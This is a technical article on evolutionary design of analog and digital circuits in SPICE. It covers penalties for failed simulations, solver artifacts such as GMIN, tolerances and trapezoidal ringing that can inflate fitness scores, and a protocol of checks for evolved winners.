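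SpiceMixer gets a similar result without refilling. It takes parents only from the 30 best netlists so far, so a failed circuit uses one simulation and is then dropped, provided that 30 better circuits exist. Uhlich and colleagues also tested four consistency checks, such as a ban on floating nodes, on a NAND gate design task. They applied each check either during or after netlist generation and ran each version three times.

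| Checks | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 |
| One check at a time | 19 of 24 |
| All four | 6 of 6 |

Three runs are too few to show whether the checks help or hurt, but the system clearly did not need them for this task. Their main benefit may be saving simulation time.

### Ranking the failures

A program could also give different penalties to different failures, for example 1,000 points for each floating node and 5,000 for an iteration that did not converge. Evolution could then improve a broken circuit one fault at a time.

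With tournament selection, ranking failed circuits against each other affects only tournaments in which every circuit failed, as long as every penalty is worse than every ordinary score. Such tournaments practically disappeared after the first round of the basic run, but in the CUT run they would still have made up 30 per cent of tournaments in generation 1 and 16 per cent in generation 2. Graded penalties are therefore most useful in runs that start with very few working circuits, and a single penalty is enough for other runs.

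If non-convergence is penalized less than a floating node, a population with few working circuits may fill with large transistor circuits that never converge, which are also the slowest to simulate. This is not known to have happened in any published run.

If the penalties are small enough to overlap with ordinary scores, a circuit can make up for a fault by performing well. In the 2026 version of SpiceMixer with a language model, Uhlich and colleagues subtract 0.05 from the reward of a circuit that simulates for each check it violates, including checks for floating nodes, missing outputs, and transistor gates connected to a supply or ground. Half of the reward is accuracy on a task that sorts flowers into three species, so a gain of 10 percentage points in accuracy offsets one violation. The rule is intended to encourage physically plausible circuits, but it does not guarantee them.

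### Partial credit

A DC sweep or a transient analysis may produce some good points and then stop. An AC analysis seldom stops partway, because when it fails, it normally fails at the operating point. Giving credit for the good points rewards circuits that work over part of the input range, and these could be a useful step towards circuits that work over all of it.

If a simulation stops early and the program simply adds up the errors in the output file, every missing point counts as having zero error. On the cube-root task, a 1-ohm resistor scores −84.5. If its simulation stopped after the first three of the 21 points, it would score about −14, so failing early would look like a major improvement. Averaging over the available points is also unsafe, since a circuit could improve its score by failing where its errors are largest. The program should give each missing point a larger penalty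 than any simulated point could receive.

No published run is known to have exploited missing data points, although missing data do occur. Uhlich and colleagues evolved latches in 2025 with a 16-nanosecond test, then simulated the winners again for 1.6 milliseconds. One winner had come within 0.0001 of a perfect reward in the short test, but the longer simulation returned incomplete SPICE data. They entered "N/A" in their results table, but an evaluator has to return a number during a run.

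### Time limits

Sapargaliyev found that simulations with convergence problems can take a hundred times as long as ordinary ones, so most runs need some limit. A time limit favors small circuits that converge easily. It can also eliminate sound circuits that are large or slow, including those whose operating point SPICE finds only by source stepping or another slow method.

Koza's memory limit always gives the same result for a given netlist. With a time limit, the same circuit may pass on an idle computer and fail on a busy one. The memory limit may have removed some working circuits, but the patent does not report whether it did.

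### Mistakes in the scoring code

A numerical loophole can also come from a few careless lines in the evaluator. Undefined numbers are a likely source. When a program divides zero by zero, standard computer arithmetic gives a value called NaN, "not a number", and any test of whether NaN is less than, equal to or greater than another number comes out false. The same test for an acceptable output can therefore give opposite results:

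```
if error <= tolerance: hits = hits + 1        # NaN is not a hit
if error >  tolerance: misses = misses + 1    # NaN is not a miss
```

A program that counts hits as 101 minus the misses would then treat an undefined output as correct.

A circuit with a NaN fitness can also win tournaments. A simple tournament starts with the first circuit drawn and replaces it whenever another has a lower fitness. If the first has a fitness of NaN, no other circuit counts as lower, so the broken one wins. In a population where 7 per cent of circuits have failed, it would win one in seven of the tournaments it enters, compared with one in fifty for a middle-ranked working circuit. The rule in the patent avoids this by stopping at any floating-point error and giving the penalty. Koza and colleagues saw overflows and divisions by zero, but no source reports a circuit that won because of a NaN.

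Output left over from an earlier simulation is another possible source of false scores. Many evaluators write a netlist to a file, run SPICE and read the results from a second file. If SPICE stops before it writes anything, the second file may still contain the previous circuit's results, and the broken circuit gets that circuit's score. If the previous circuit was the best so far, the broken one becomes a favoured parent. This is also only a possibility, but it would be hard to notice during a run because the score looks normal.

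A safe evaluator begins with the penalty and replaces it only after every check has passed:

```
score = penalty
delete the old output file
run the simulator
if there is no error message
   and all 101 points are present
   and every value is a finite number:
       score = weighted error
return score
```

### Failure rules in published systems

Reproducing an evolutionary run requires the rule for failed simulations, and most of these papers do not give one alongside their fitness measure.

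| System | Ordinary score | How the system limits failures | Score for a failed simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn and colleagues | sum of errors, lower is better | an encoding that nearly always gives a connected circuit | none stated with the fitness |
| SpiceMixer, Uhlich and colleagues, 2025 | average of several subscores, from −1 to 1 | wiring rules and checks for random circuits | none stated with the reward |
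| *SPECS*, 2026 | 1 − E, higher is better | mutations that avoid floating nodes | none stated with the fitness |
| SpiceMixer with a language model, Uhlich and colleagues, 2026 | accuracy and voltage score, minus penalties | 0.05 off for each violated check | −1 |

*SPECS* states that its mutations guarantee electrically valid circuits. It defines a floating node as one with fewer than two connections, but having at least two connections at every node does not ensure that the simulator will converge on a circuit with up to 50 components. Some simulations may therefore still fail, and the program must give those circuits a score.

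A failure score that is safe in one system may not be safe in another. The language-model version of SpiceMixer gives failed circuits −1, which is well below the score of a circuit that does nothing. If all three outputs stay at 0 volts and the program always breaks the tie in favor of the same species, that circuit is right a third of the time and its reward is about 0.37 before any deductions. On the cube-root task of *SPECS*, however, a circuit with no output scores about −98 and a wire scores −84.5. A failure score of −1 would rank every failed circuit above both, and the run would select for circuits that crash the simulator.

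The rule also needs to cover circuits that fail only some of their simulations. The language-model version tests each circuit under 17 combinations of manufacturing variation, supply voltage and temperature, and averages the rewards. A circuit that earns 0.9 in 16 of them and fails to simulate in the other has a fitness of −1 if any failure disqualifies it, about 0.79 if the −1 counts only for the failed test, and 0.9 if the program leaves that test out. Uhlich and colleagues write that the candidate gets −1 when "a simulation fails", which suggests that a single failure disqualifies it.

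## When does a circuit score well only because of the solver's settings?

A simulation can finish without an error message and still return voltages that a real circuit would never produce, in which case the evaluator assigns no penalty. The voltages may depend on GMIN, the tolerances, the first guess or, in a transient analysis, how the simulator steps through time. The worked cases below follow from the equations, but there is little evidence that evolution has exploited such effects.

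### GMIN as a hidden component

GMIN normally carries far less current than the components around it. Where every nearby transistor has switched off, it can carry far more.

A widely used SPICE model of the 2N3904, a common npn transistor, has a saturation current of 6.734 femtoamperes, which is roughly the leakage through a reverse-biased junction in the model. At 5 volts, the default GMIN carries 5 picoamperes, about 740 times as much.

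In this circuit, all three transistors are off because each one has its base and emitter on the same node:

```
VCC  vcc  0        5
Q1   vcc  x   x    2N3904
Q2   vcc  x   x    2N3904
Q3   x    0   0    2N3904
```

`Q1` and `Q2` run side by side from the supply to node `x`, and `Q3` runs from `x` to ground. If only the transistors' own leakage mattered, the upper pair could pass twice as much current as `Q3`, so it would need only V<sub>T</sub> ln 2, about 18 millivolts, across it to match `Q3`'s current, and `x` would sit at 4.98 volts. With the default GMIN, each transistor instead acts like a resistor of a million megohms. Two are in parallel above `x` and one is below it, so `x` sits at about two thirds of the supply voltage.

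| GMIN (siemens) | Voltage at `x` |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>−12</sup> (default) | 3.34 V |
| 10<sup>−13</sup> | 3.36 V |
| 10<sup>−14</sup> | 3.56 V |
| 10<sup>−15</sup> | 4.95 V |
| 0 | 4.98 V |

The table treats each transistor as its saturation current in parallel with GMIN. Tighter tolerances would not change the default result, because SPICE solves the equations accurately and GMIN is part of them. Wiring checks would not help either, because *SPECS* counts an internal node as floating if fewer than two component pins touch it, and five pins touch `x`.

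A 1-kilohm load at `x` would hide the effect by pulling the node to practically 0 volts. The effect matters when `x` drives something that draws almost no current, such as the gate of a field-effect transistor. A p-channel transistor with its source at 5 volts and its gate at `x` would have 1.66 volts between gate and source, enough to switch many such transistors on. With GMIN at 10<sup>−15</sup> it would have 0.05 volts and stay off. A conductance that carries picoamperes would determine whether milliamperes flow elsewhere in the circuit. Because this divider draws almost no current from the supply, selection might even favor it over one made of resistors.

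Parish suggests keeping the current through GMIN below the relative error tolerance. Here the limit would be 0.1 per cent of 7 femtoamperes, and the current through the default GMIN is more than 700,000 times that.

### What the tolerances let through

One of Koza's 1997 problems was to evolve a voltage reference, a circuit that outputs 2 volts whatever the supply voltage and temperature. The fitness adds up the errors at 105 test points, and the best evolved circuit scored 6.6. At 2 volts, the default convergence test lets the solver stop once the voltage changes by less than about 2 millivolts between iterations. If the simulated output were wrong by that much at every point, the errors would add up to 0.21 volts before any weighting. That is about 3 per cent of 6.6, which is too little to explain the circuit's score but could reverse the order of two circuits whose scores differ by 0.1.

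The 2-millivolt limit applies to the last Newton step, and the remaining error is usually much smaller. Near the solution of a diode-like equation, Newton iteration turns an error of e into roughly e²/(2V<sub>T</sub>), so a 2-millivolt error becomes about 0.08 millivolts. With that error at each point, the 105 points would together contribute only about 0.008 volts.

The remaining error can also be much larger than the last step. If a faulty device model gives a slope ten times too steep, each iteration covers only a tenth of the remaining distance to the solution. When a step falls to 2 millivolts, the solution is still 18 millivolts away. Over 105 points, that adds up to 1.9 volts, more than a quarter of the best circuit's score.

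A DC sweep could turn this fault into a better score. For example, the true output of a voltage reference might rise by 1 millivolt at each of 20 sweep steps. The simulator starts each point from the previous solution and stops after two iterations, because its updates are already below 2 millivolts. By the end of the sweep, the simulated output is about 4.2 millivolts behind the true one, so it has risen by 15.8 millivolts instead of 20. This makes the reference look about a fifth flatter than it is, and the task rewards flatness.

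The difference between published scores can be about the size of the error that the solver's tolerance allows. Uhlich and colleagues rank the NAND gates from their 2025 system by how far the reward falls short of a perfect 1. The best gate falls short by less than 10<sup>−9</sup> and the second best by 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. The reward appears to average 15 subscores, each based on a normalised squared error, so the second gate's shortfall could come from a single measurement that misses its target by about 0.1 per cent, which is the default RELTOL. The best gate is 3 picoseconds faster on average than the second best, and a simulation with tighter tolerances might reverse their ranking.

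Filters made of resistors, inductors and capacitors avoid this problem because the simulator doesn't iterate on linear circuits, so RELTOL doesn't affect the result. This is the only reason tiny filter scores are meaningful. Koza's ladder filter scored 0.00781, but an uncertainty of 0.1 per cent at each of the 61 passband points would add up to 0.061, nearly eight times the score.

Linear circuits are still open to rounding error. Sapargaliyev's support resistors of a microohm and a gigaohm have conductances of 10<sup>6</sup> and 10<sup>−9</sup> siemens, which the simulator adds together wherever both resistors meet at a node. Standard 64-bit numbers near 10<sup>6</sup> are about 10<sup>−10</sup> apart, so rounding can change the gigaohm resistor's contribution by up to about 6 per cent. A filter with 1-kilohm terminations would not show this error, because the terminations have a million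 times the conductance of the gigaohm resistor. At a transistor base that gets its only bias through the gigaohm resistor, the error could carry over into the collector current.

### Circuits with more than one answer

Some circuits have several valid operating points, and the simulator returns only one of them. For example, take the component from the earlier section on simulator failures that carries v³ − 2v milliamperes to ground, and let a source feed an adjustable current into its node. When the source current is zero, the equation balances at −1.41, 0 and +1.41 volts. The simulator's route decides which of these it reports:

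| How the simulator reaches zero source current | Reported voltage |
|---|---|
| Operating-point analysis with a first guess of 0 V | 0 V |
| DC sweep upwards from −2 mA | −1.41 V |
| DC sweep downwards from +2 mA | +1.41 V |

The 0-volt solution is an unstable equilibrium, so any slight disturbance would push a physical circuit to one of the other two voltages. SPICE returns it because the first guess already satisfies the equation. Tighter tolerances make no difference, since all three voltages are exact solutions.

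Parish describes the rules that produce this behaviour. An operating-point analysis starts with every node at 0 volts, except those connected directly to a source. A DC sweep starts each point from the previous solution, so it follows one branch of solutions until that branch ends. In the example, the upward sweep stays on the negative branch until the source current reaches about +1.09 milliamperes, and then the voltage jumps.

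Evolution can produce such circuits by accident, because any random connection from an output back to an input may create positive feedback. A fitness measure that sweeps the input in one direction scores only one branch. Koza's cube-root task, for instance, swept the input from −250 to +250 millivolts. A circuit with two branches could match the target perfectly on the branch this sweep follows, but settle on the other if it is switched on with the input already at 100 millivolts.

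Voltage references are especially prone to this problem. Many standard designs have a second stable state in which almost no current flows, so engineers add a start-up circuit to force the reference out of it. An evolutionary program adds a start-up circuit only if the fitness measure exposes that state.

### Time steps that create or hide oscillations

In a transient analysis, the simulator works out how fast a quantity changes from its values at successive time points. SPICE's default method is the trapezoidal rule. For an inductor L and a time step h, it gives

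v<sub>new</sub> = (2L/h)(i<sub>new</sub> − i<sub>old</sub>) − v<sub>old</sub>

Suppose the current has been rising steadily, with 1 volt across the inductor, and then stops changing. The true voltage drops to zero. In the formula, the two currents are now equal, so v<sub>new</sub> = −v<sub>old</sub>, and the simulated voltage alternates between −1 and +1 volt without dying away. Engineers call this trapezoidal ringing. With a 10-nanosecond step, it looks like a 50-megahertz oscillation.

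An evaluator that measures an oscillator's frequency by counting sign changes would give credit for this artifact. A test that reads the output only once could also give a wrong score. In the 2026 version of SpiceMixer that uses a language model, Uhlich and colleagues present each input sample for 8 nanoseconds and read the outputs at the end. If an output were ringing between a right and a wrong value, its score would depend on where the last time step landed. There is no sign that this happened in their runs, but the output file would not show it because, as Parish points out, SPICE cannot print a warning about an integration error that it does not detect.

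Other integration methods can cause the opposite error. Backward Euler, which SPICE also offers, multiplies the amplitude of an ideal inductor-capacitor oscillation by 1/√(1 + (2πh/T)²) at each step, where h is the time step and T is the period. With 100 steps per cycle, the simulated oscillation loses 18 per cent of its amplitude per cycle, although the ideal circuit loses none. A working oscillator whose amplitude should grow by 10 per cent per cycle would therefore die out in the simulation and score badly.

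Even with a good method, an oscillator may never start. Every oscillator has an operating point where its voltages and currents stay constant, and a transient analysis normally begins there. Electrical noise pushes a physical oscillator away from that point. An ordinary transient analysis contains no noise, so unless the test includes a disturbance, only the solver's errors can start the oscillation. At 10 per cent growth per cycle, an error of 1 microvolt takes 145 cycles to reach 1 volt, while an error of 10<sup>−15</sup> volts takes about 360. In a test that lasts 200 cycles, the same netlist could oscillate with loose tolerances and stay flat with tight ones.

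Time-step size is another source of error. SPICE lengthens its time steps when little is happening in the circuit, and Parish warns that it may then miss a short pulse. An evolved circuit with a brief, unwanted spike at its output would then score the same as one without the spike.

### Has evolution exploited any of this?

Very few cases are documented, and only one clearly shows that an evolved circuit's good result depended on how the simulator reached its solution. That case comes from a hobbyist's informal account of using ngspice and an evolutionary program to design voltage references from resistors and 2N3904 and 2N3906 transistors. One promising circuit, with eight transistors and ten resistors, had an output that looked stable when the input voltage rose from 4 to 10 volts in steps of 0.1 volts.

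The hobbyist then changed only the starting voltage of the sweep, to 0 volts, and the output was almost zero over the whole range, including from 4 to 10 volts. Further tests gave the near-zero output when the sweep began below 3.8441 volts and the good output when it began at 3.8443 volts or higher.

This pattern fits a circuit with two operating points, one of them the dead state of an ordinary voltage reference. But a false solution could also persist from one sweep point to the next, and the hobbyist neither determined which output was correct nor built the circuit. Under either explanation, the circuit gave a good result because of where the sweep began. The account does not show that evolution favoured the circuit for this reason, since a sound reference would have scored just as well.

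Two cases from earlier sections are weaker examples. The 2025 latch from Uhlich and colleagues returned incomplete data in a longer simulation, which could happen with a fragile circuit or with a sound one that is hard to simulate in SPICE. Nothing indicates that the short test gave wrong voltages. The flat 0.8-volt response among Koza's random filters is unexplained, but it had no lasting effect because the run soon found much better circuits.

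There is far better evidence for errors in simplified simulators. In 2008, Žaloudek and Sekanina, in *Transistor-Level Evolution of Digital Circuits Using a Special Circuit Simulator*, described a program about 200 times faster than SPICE that represents every voltage as one of six logic levels. They used it to evolve digital circuits and then checked the winners in SPICE:

| Evolved circuit | Runs with a perfect score in the fast simulator | Runs whose circuit also worked in SPICE |
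|---|---|---|
| Switchable NAND/NOR gate | 100% | 33% |
| Two-input multiplexer, up to 15 transistors | 100% | 49% |
| Two-input multiplexer, up to 8 transistors | 95% | 19% |
| Full adder, up to 30 transistors | 85% | 20% |
| Full adder, up to 23 transistors | 10% | 0% |

Most of the faulty NAND/NOR gates gave a wrong output for only one of the eight input combinations. The cause was a crude transistor model, not a solver setting, so these figures don't measure how often SPICE itself misleads evolution. They do show that a perfect score can be unreliable when the evaluator has systematic errors. Žaloudek and Sekanina could measure the problem because they simulated the winners again in a more accurate program. No comparable count appears to exist for circuits evolved in SPICE and simulated again with different solver settings.

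Collections of specification-gaming examples, in which a system scores well without doing what the designer wanted, include evolved circuits, usually ones that ran on physical hardware. One was meant to be an oscillator but worked as a radio that picked up signals from nearby equipment. Adrian Thompson's tone discriminator, which Sapargaliyev discusses, used 20 cells of a programmable chip to tell a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one. Attempts to analyse how it worked failed, and it was sensitive to temperature and to variations between components. Both circuits relied on real physical effects, so they worked at least where they evolved, whereas a circuit that relies on GMIN or trapezoidal ringing would work only in the simulator.

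### Rare, unreported or screened out?

Solver loopholes may be rare. Many published runs evolve linear filters, which can be solved without Newton iteration, so false convergence can't affect their scores. Transistor circuits usually drive a load resistor, whose conductance is much larger than GMIN. This makes GMIN's effect negligible at the output, but not necessarily at every internal node.

On the other hand, evolution tries many circuits. Koza's ladder filter run evaluated about 21 million. In a transistor run of the same size, a numerical error that improved the score of one circuit in a million would affect about 21 circuits, and selection would preserve the best of them. *SPECS*, for example, copies the best circuits of each active species unchanged into the next generation and gives the most offspring to the species with the best single member. This helps it build on good circuits,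 but one false high score could steer a species for many generations.

These cases are also probably under-reported. An engineer is supposed to have a reasonable idea of the result before running a simulation, but a fitness function has no prior estimate to compare with the output, so it has to treat the output as correct. Parish therefore sees an "inherent incompatibility" between circuit simulators and genetic algorithms. The thesis lists two possible consequences, that evolution settles on a circuit that doesn't solve the problem and that it throws good circuits away, but gives no example of a circuit that won through solver error. A research group that found one would probably fix the evaluator and run the evolution again, and might see no reason to publish the failure. The hobbyist found the voltage reference's second behaviour only by plotting a wider input range than the original test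 used.

Some evaluators may screen out fragile circuits without aiming to. Uhlich and colleagues average each circuit's reward over the 17 test combinations from the previous section, partly to avoid circuits that exploit artifacts of idealised transistor models. Temperature changes can also reveal that a circuit depends on GMIN. In the 2N3904 model, the saturation current grows about 1,800-fold between 27 and 85 °C, to about 12 picoamperes. This exceeds the current through GMIN, so node `x` in the three-transistor example would move from 3.34 to 4.96 volts, and a circuit that needed 3.34 volts there would fail.

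However, only eight of the 17 combinations are at 85 °C, and averaging the scores would still reward the circuit for the other nine. Changing the temperature or supply also doesn't change the solver's tolerances or integration method, and if a circuit has two operating points, the solver could find the same favourable one in all 17 tests.

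## How can a designer check that a winning circuit does not depend on the simulator?

A designer can change simulator settings that a physical circuit doesn't have, such as RELTOL, GMIN and the first guess, and rerun the simulation. If the output changes materially, part of the circuit's score came from the simulation. These checks take seconds. Slower checks involve altering the circuit, building it in hardware or using a different simulator, and they also test whether the design would work outside the original program.

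### Changing the solver's settings

The easiest check is to tighten the tolerances, for instance by lowering RELTOL, VNTOL and ABSTOL by a factor of 1,000. With the faulty device model in the previous section, the solver would then stop about 18 microvolts short of the solution instead of 18 millivolts, and the designer would see the output change. A circuit that fails to converge at the tighter settings is not necessarily fragile, because a sound amplifier may need more iterations than the default limit allows.

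A designer can test whether a circuit depends on GMIN by reducing it and simulating again, but a tenfold reduction may be too small to reveal the problem. In the three-transistor divider from the previous section, a tenfold reduction moves node `x` by only 0.02 volts, while a thousandfold reduction moves it by about 1.6 volts. Raising GMIN would not reveal the dependence, because GMIN already controls the node. A large shift shows that the design depends on picoamperes of leakage, but not which voltage a real circuit would produce.

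For a transient analysis, the designer can halve the maximum time step and switch the integration method. Trapezoidal ringing doubles in frequency when the step halves, while a real oscillation stays at the same frequency.

### Repair resistors and starting voltages

A designer can next make each resistor that the repair program added ten times larger and then ten times smaller. In the earlier pnp amplifier, raising the repair resistor to 10 gigaohms would cut the gain from about 17 to less than 2. Deleting the resistors is less informative because the matrix may become singular, and that failure shows only that SPICE cannot solve the circuit without the resistor.

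A designer can also replace the resistor with a component that exists on a chip. In the Heidelberg doctoral thesis *Evolution of Transistor Circuits*, Trefzer (2006) connects a floating node to a small transistor wired as a reverse-biased diode. The simulation then succeeds, and a manufacturer could build the leakage path.

To look for additional operating points, the designer gives the simulator different starting voltages, sweeps the input in both directions, and ramps the supply up from zero as if switching the circuit on. The starting voltages must be well spread. With the earlier cubic component and no source current, Newton iteration from 0.5 volts ends at the unstable 0-volt solution, while a start from 2 volts finds a stable one. Any number of starts can miss a solution, so finding only one operating point does not prove that there are no others.

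### Component values, temperature and supply

Real components come in standard values and vary around them. Kim, Wong and Lipson (2009), in *Automated synthesis of resilient and tamper-evident analog circuits*, replaced the component values in their evolved filters with the nearest ones in the E-12 series, which has twelve values per factor of ten. That can shift a value by up to about 11 per cent. Filters evolved to tolerate damage lost little performance, but the performance of filters evolved to stop working after any tampering changed.

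Small random changes to component values expose designs that rely on an exact balance, whether the cause is numerical or physical. Comparing changes of two sizes helps to tell these causes apart. If a circuit's behaviour varies smoothly with its component values, a 0.01 per cent change should have roughly a hundredth of the effect of a 1 per cent change. If the smaller change has as much effect as the larger one, the solver is probably stopping at different places or jumping between operating points.

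Temperature and supply tests matter for any circuit that someone will use. Koza and colleagues give typical ranges of −40 to +105 °C and 90 to 110 per cent of the nominal supply, along with "fast", "typical" and "slow" transistors. Such tests can also expose a dependence on GMIN but may miss a second operating point, as the previous section showed.

### A second simulator

In 1997, Koza's group re-simulated all their evolved circuits in a commercial program from MicroSim. This is a useful check on their own modified SPICE, because a separate program would not contain the same bugs.

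Rerunning a circuit in MicroSim's simulator, PSpice, is a weaker check on numerical loopholes because PSpice also descends from Berkeley SPICE, uses Newton iteration, and has the same default RELTOL and GMIN. Given the same transistor parameters, both programs would compute the same GMIN-controlled voltage at node `x`. If the netlist still contains its gigaohm resistors, PSpice will also reproduce their effect. The agreement on the filters is reassuring but unsurprising, because linear circuits leave the solver little room for error.

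Trefzer evaluated circuits with Berkeley SPICE or ngspice and validated the results with Cadence's commercial tools. Both used descriptions of the same 0.6-micrometre manufacturing process, so agreement between them would not confirm that the transistor model is accurate. The rechecks by Žaloudek and Sekanina exposed so many faulty circuits because a six-level logic simulator has very little in common with SPICE. A second simulator provides a stronger check if it uses different numerical methods, a different GMIN setting and, if possible, a more detailed transistor model.

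### Building the circuit

A designer can test everything at once by building the circuit. Kim and colleagues noted that no simulation-based study in the literature had built and tested its evolved circuits. They built four of their filters, drove them with a 2-volt sine wave and measured the output at 12 frequencies from 41 Hz to 100 kHz. The robust filters behaved much as SPICE had predicted, but in all four the low-frequency output was 910 to 960 millivolts instead of 1 volt.

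That shortfall is much larger than any solver error in a linear filter. If it held across the passband, it would add between 24 and 55 to the fitness under Koza's scoring rule, where the best filters score below 0.01. Kim and colleagues do not explain the shortfall, but a resistance of 80 to 200 ohms in the signal path would produce it, and the wire in large inductors is a plausible source of that resistance.

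When a built circuit fails, the designer still has to find out whether the solver, the transistor model or the parts caused the failure. The checks that take less work narrow this down, so it makes sense to run them first.

### An illustrative protocol

The limits below are illustrative, not a published standard. They are for an evolved transistor amplifier with a target gain of 100 (40 decibels), the same target as in the 2004 work by Koza and colleagues.

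| Check | Change | Simulations | Pass limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | none, but in a fresh process with old output deleted | 1 | identical result |
| Tolerances | RELTOL 10<sup>−6</sup>, VNTOL 1 nanovolt, ABSTOL 10<sup>−15</sup> A | 1 | gain moves by less than 0.1%, steady output by less than 1 mV |
| GMIN | 10<sup>−15</sup> siemens | 1 | gain moves by less than 1%, steady output by less than 10 mV |
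| Repair resistors | ten times larger, then ten times smaller | 2 | same as for GMIN |
| Starting point | 20 random sets of starting voltages, a sweep each way, a supply ramp | 23 | every converged run within 1 mV of the original; the ramp must converge |
| Component values | 100 copies, each value changed at random by up to 5% | 100 | gain between 80 and 120 in at least 95 copies |
| Temperature and supply | −40, 27 and 105 °C, each at 90, 100 and 110% supply | 9 | gain between 80 and 120 in all nine |
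| Second simulator | different solver, and a different transistor model if available | 1 | gain within 5% of the original |
| Construction | three copies on a bench | none | gain between 80 and 120 in all three |

The limits for the solver settings are strict because changing those settings does not change the physical circuit. The limits for component values and temperature are looser because even a good amplifier's performance varies with them. The whole list takes 138 simulations, or about 35 seconds at a quarter of a second each, which is roughly the speed of Koza's 1997 system.

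No single check can replace the others. The three-transistor divider passes the tolerance check but fails the GMIN check. The pnp amplifier passes both but fails the repair-resistor check. The cubic component fails only when the starting point changes.

### From a chip into a simulator

The best-documented transfer test went from chip to simulator. Trefzer evolved circuits on the Heidelberg transistor array, a chip with 256 transistor cells that software can connect in different ways. The program loaded each candidate onto the chip and scored its measured output, so solver error could not affect the result.

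Trefzer evolved six logic gates and a comparator on a chip, with 50 runs for each, and simulated the best circuit from every run in SPICE. A comparator's output shows which of two input voltages is higher. Between 50 and 70 per cent of the logic gates failed in SPICE. About half of the comparators failed in a DC simulation, and about three quarters in a transient one. At least one good circuit of each type worked as well in the DC simulation as on the chip.

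Mrazek and Vasicek, in *Acceleration of Transistor-Level Evolution using Xilinx Zynq Platform*, reasonably conclude from these failures that evolved circuits depend heavily on the platform they evolved on, but the platform here was a chip in which every connection passes through electronic switches with resistance and capacitance. Trefzer's netlists represented each switch by its average resistance, 330 ohms in most places and 2,310 ohms at a transistor's gate. They left out the capacitance, so Trefzer expected the transient results to be worse. A more complete netlist with every switch transistor was available, but the aim was to find circuits that would work without the chip's wiring.

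Other causes were in the circuits themselves. Some had transistor gates connected only to each other, so their behaviour depended on charge left over from earlier configurations. Many joined two input signals directly, so the switch resistances determined how the signals mixed. Trefzer suspects this mixing was the main reason for the failures. One such circuit acted as a comparator on the chip and in a simulation that included switch resistances, but as a simple inverter when the netlist contained only transistors.

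The failure rates also include circuits that never worked well. XOR gates were hard to evolve, and many runs ended with a poor one even on the chip. The figure of about half is therefore not an estimate of how often SPICE misjudges a sound circuit, and it is even further from an estimate of how often solver settings cause SPICE to do so.

Trefzer also measured the winning circuits on two other copies of the array and found that they did not depend on one particular chip. The logic gates worked equally well on all three chips. The comparators were slightly worse on the other two, with 150 to 250 millivolts of additional error. Evolution had adapted the circuits to features that all the chips shared, much as it might adapt a circuit to GMIN in SPICE.

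### Perturbing circuits during evolution

A designer can also make the perturbation part of the fitness. Kim and colleagues did this for lowpass filters by simulating damage to each component in turn, placing a resistor across it to imitate a partial short or in series with it to imitate a partial disconnection. The worst result at each tested damage level determined the score. They then measured robustness by summing the worst-case scores over 101 damage levels. Each score is one divided by the total weighted error, so higher is better.

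| Damage | How the filter evolved | Robustness (average of five runs) | Highest score at any damage level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial short | without damage | 1.63 | 0.30 |
| Partial short | with two damage levels | 3.11 | 0.18 |
| Partial disconnection | without damage | 1.14 | 0.30 |
| Partial disconnection | with two damage levels | 1.23 | 0.02 |

The rows with damage show the most robust of the schemes tried. Robustness to shorts nearly doubled, but accuracy fell somewhat. For disconnections, the gain in robustness was smaller than the variation between runs, and the best score fell, with total error rising from about 3 to about 50. The robust filters had 9 or 10 components, about as many as the ordinary ones.

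The extra computation was modest because the program stopped testing a candidate once one result fell below the worst parent's score. The scheme that worked best for shorts used about 519,000 simulations, against 200,000 for ordinary evolution. Without early stopping, it would have needed more than 2 million.

These filters contained only resistors, inductors and capacitors, so the results are not evidence about convergence or GMIN. A transistor circuit that still works when any one component is bridged by 500 ohms probably does not need a million-megohm path across that component, but no experiment has tested this.

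### Checking the winner or every candidate

Koza's 1997 runs needed about 38.6 million evaluations per result, at about a quarter of a second each. That is 112 days of processor time, or 42 hours on 64 processors. One additional simulation for every candidate would double the run time to 84 hours. Running all 138 simulations from the protocol on only the final winner would add about half a minute.

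A designer who checks only the winner may find that it fails at the end of a 42-hour run, when much of the population may share its flaw. If a fraction p of runs end in a fragile circuit, the designer needs 1/(1 − p) runs on average to get a sound one. An additional simulation that doubles the computing time of every run is therefore worthwhile only if p exceeds one half, even if it catches every fragile circuit. Nobody has measured p for solver settings.

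A compromise is to recheck only the best circuits. At 640,000 circuits per generation, 38.6 million evaluations is about 60 generations. Running ten more simulations on the best 100 circuits in each generation would add 60,000 simulations, less than 0.2 per cent of the total. The program could then give each of these circuits its worst score from the ten, so that a fragile circuit would lose its advantage before its descendants spread.

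Temperature and supply voltage are different, because a run that tests every circuit at 27 °C does not select for circuits that work at 105 °C. Almost every winner might then fail, so these tests belong in the run even though they add computing time. Koza and colleagues point out that testing each additional condition at its two extremes doubles the computing time, and including the nominal value triples it. Three temperatures, three supply voltages and three transistor speeds make 27 combinations, which would lengthen a 42-hour run to 47 days. On the 1,000-processor machine that the group used from 2000, which was about 68 times as fast, the same run would take about 17 hours.

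Another way to make time for the checks is to evolve circuits in a faster simulator and run SPICE only on the winners. Mrazek and Vasicek built a simulator with seven logic levels, using SPICE to work out how each transistor should behave. It took 34 to 253 microseconds per circuit, compared with 49 to 237 milliseconds for ngspice. They show that one evolved XOR gate reaches the full voltage range in SPICE. But they count a run as successful when its circuit scores perfectly in the fast simulator, and they do not report how many of the winners also worked in SPICE.

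Recent systems mostly check winning circuits, if they check any. Uhlich and colleagues ran their longer latch test because a circuit that stores its state only as charge can pass a short test and lose the state later. Three of SpiceMixer's four latches had perfect scores in the short test, and two kept them in the long one. Circuits from random search lost much more. Their rewards were at most 0.0027 below perfect in the short test and 0.023 to 0.055 below in the long one. The longer test also used a time step 1,000 times as long, so a score could change because the circuit lost its state or because the simulation was coarser.

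Uhlich and colleagues set aside some of their flower classifier's data for validation. The circuit with the best training score had unstable waveforms with decaying or overshooting edges, while the one with the best validation score had steadier waveforms. They also added noise to the inputs, and at 200 millivolts the accuracy fell from 89 to about 70 per cent. These tests show whether a circuit handles new or noisy inputs, but not whether its voltages depend on the solver settings.

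The wiring rules in *SPECS* cannot detect solver error, but its evolved circuits and schematics are in a supplementary repository, so other researchers can run the solver checks on them.
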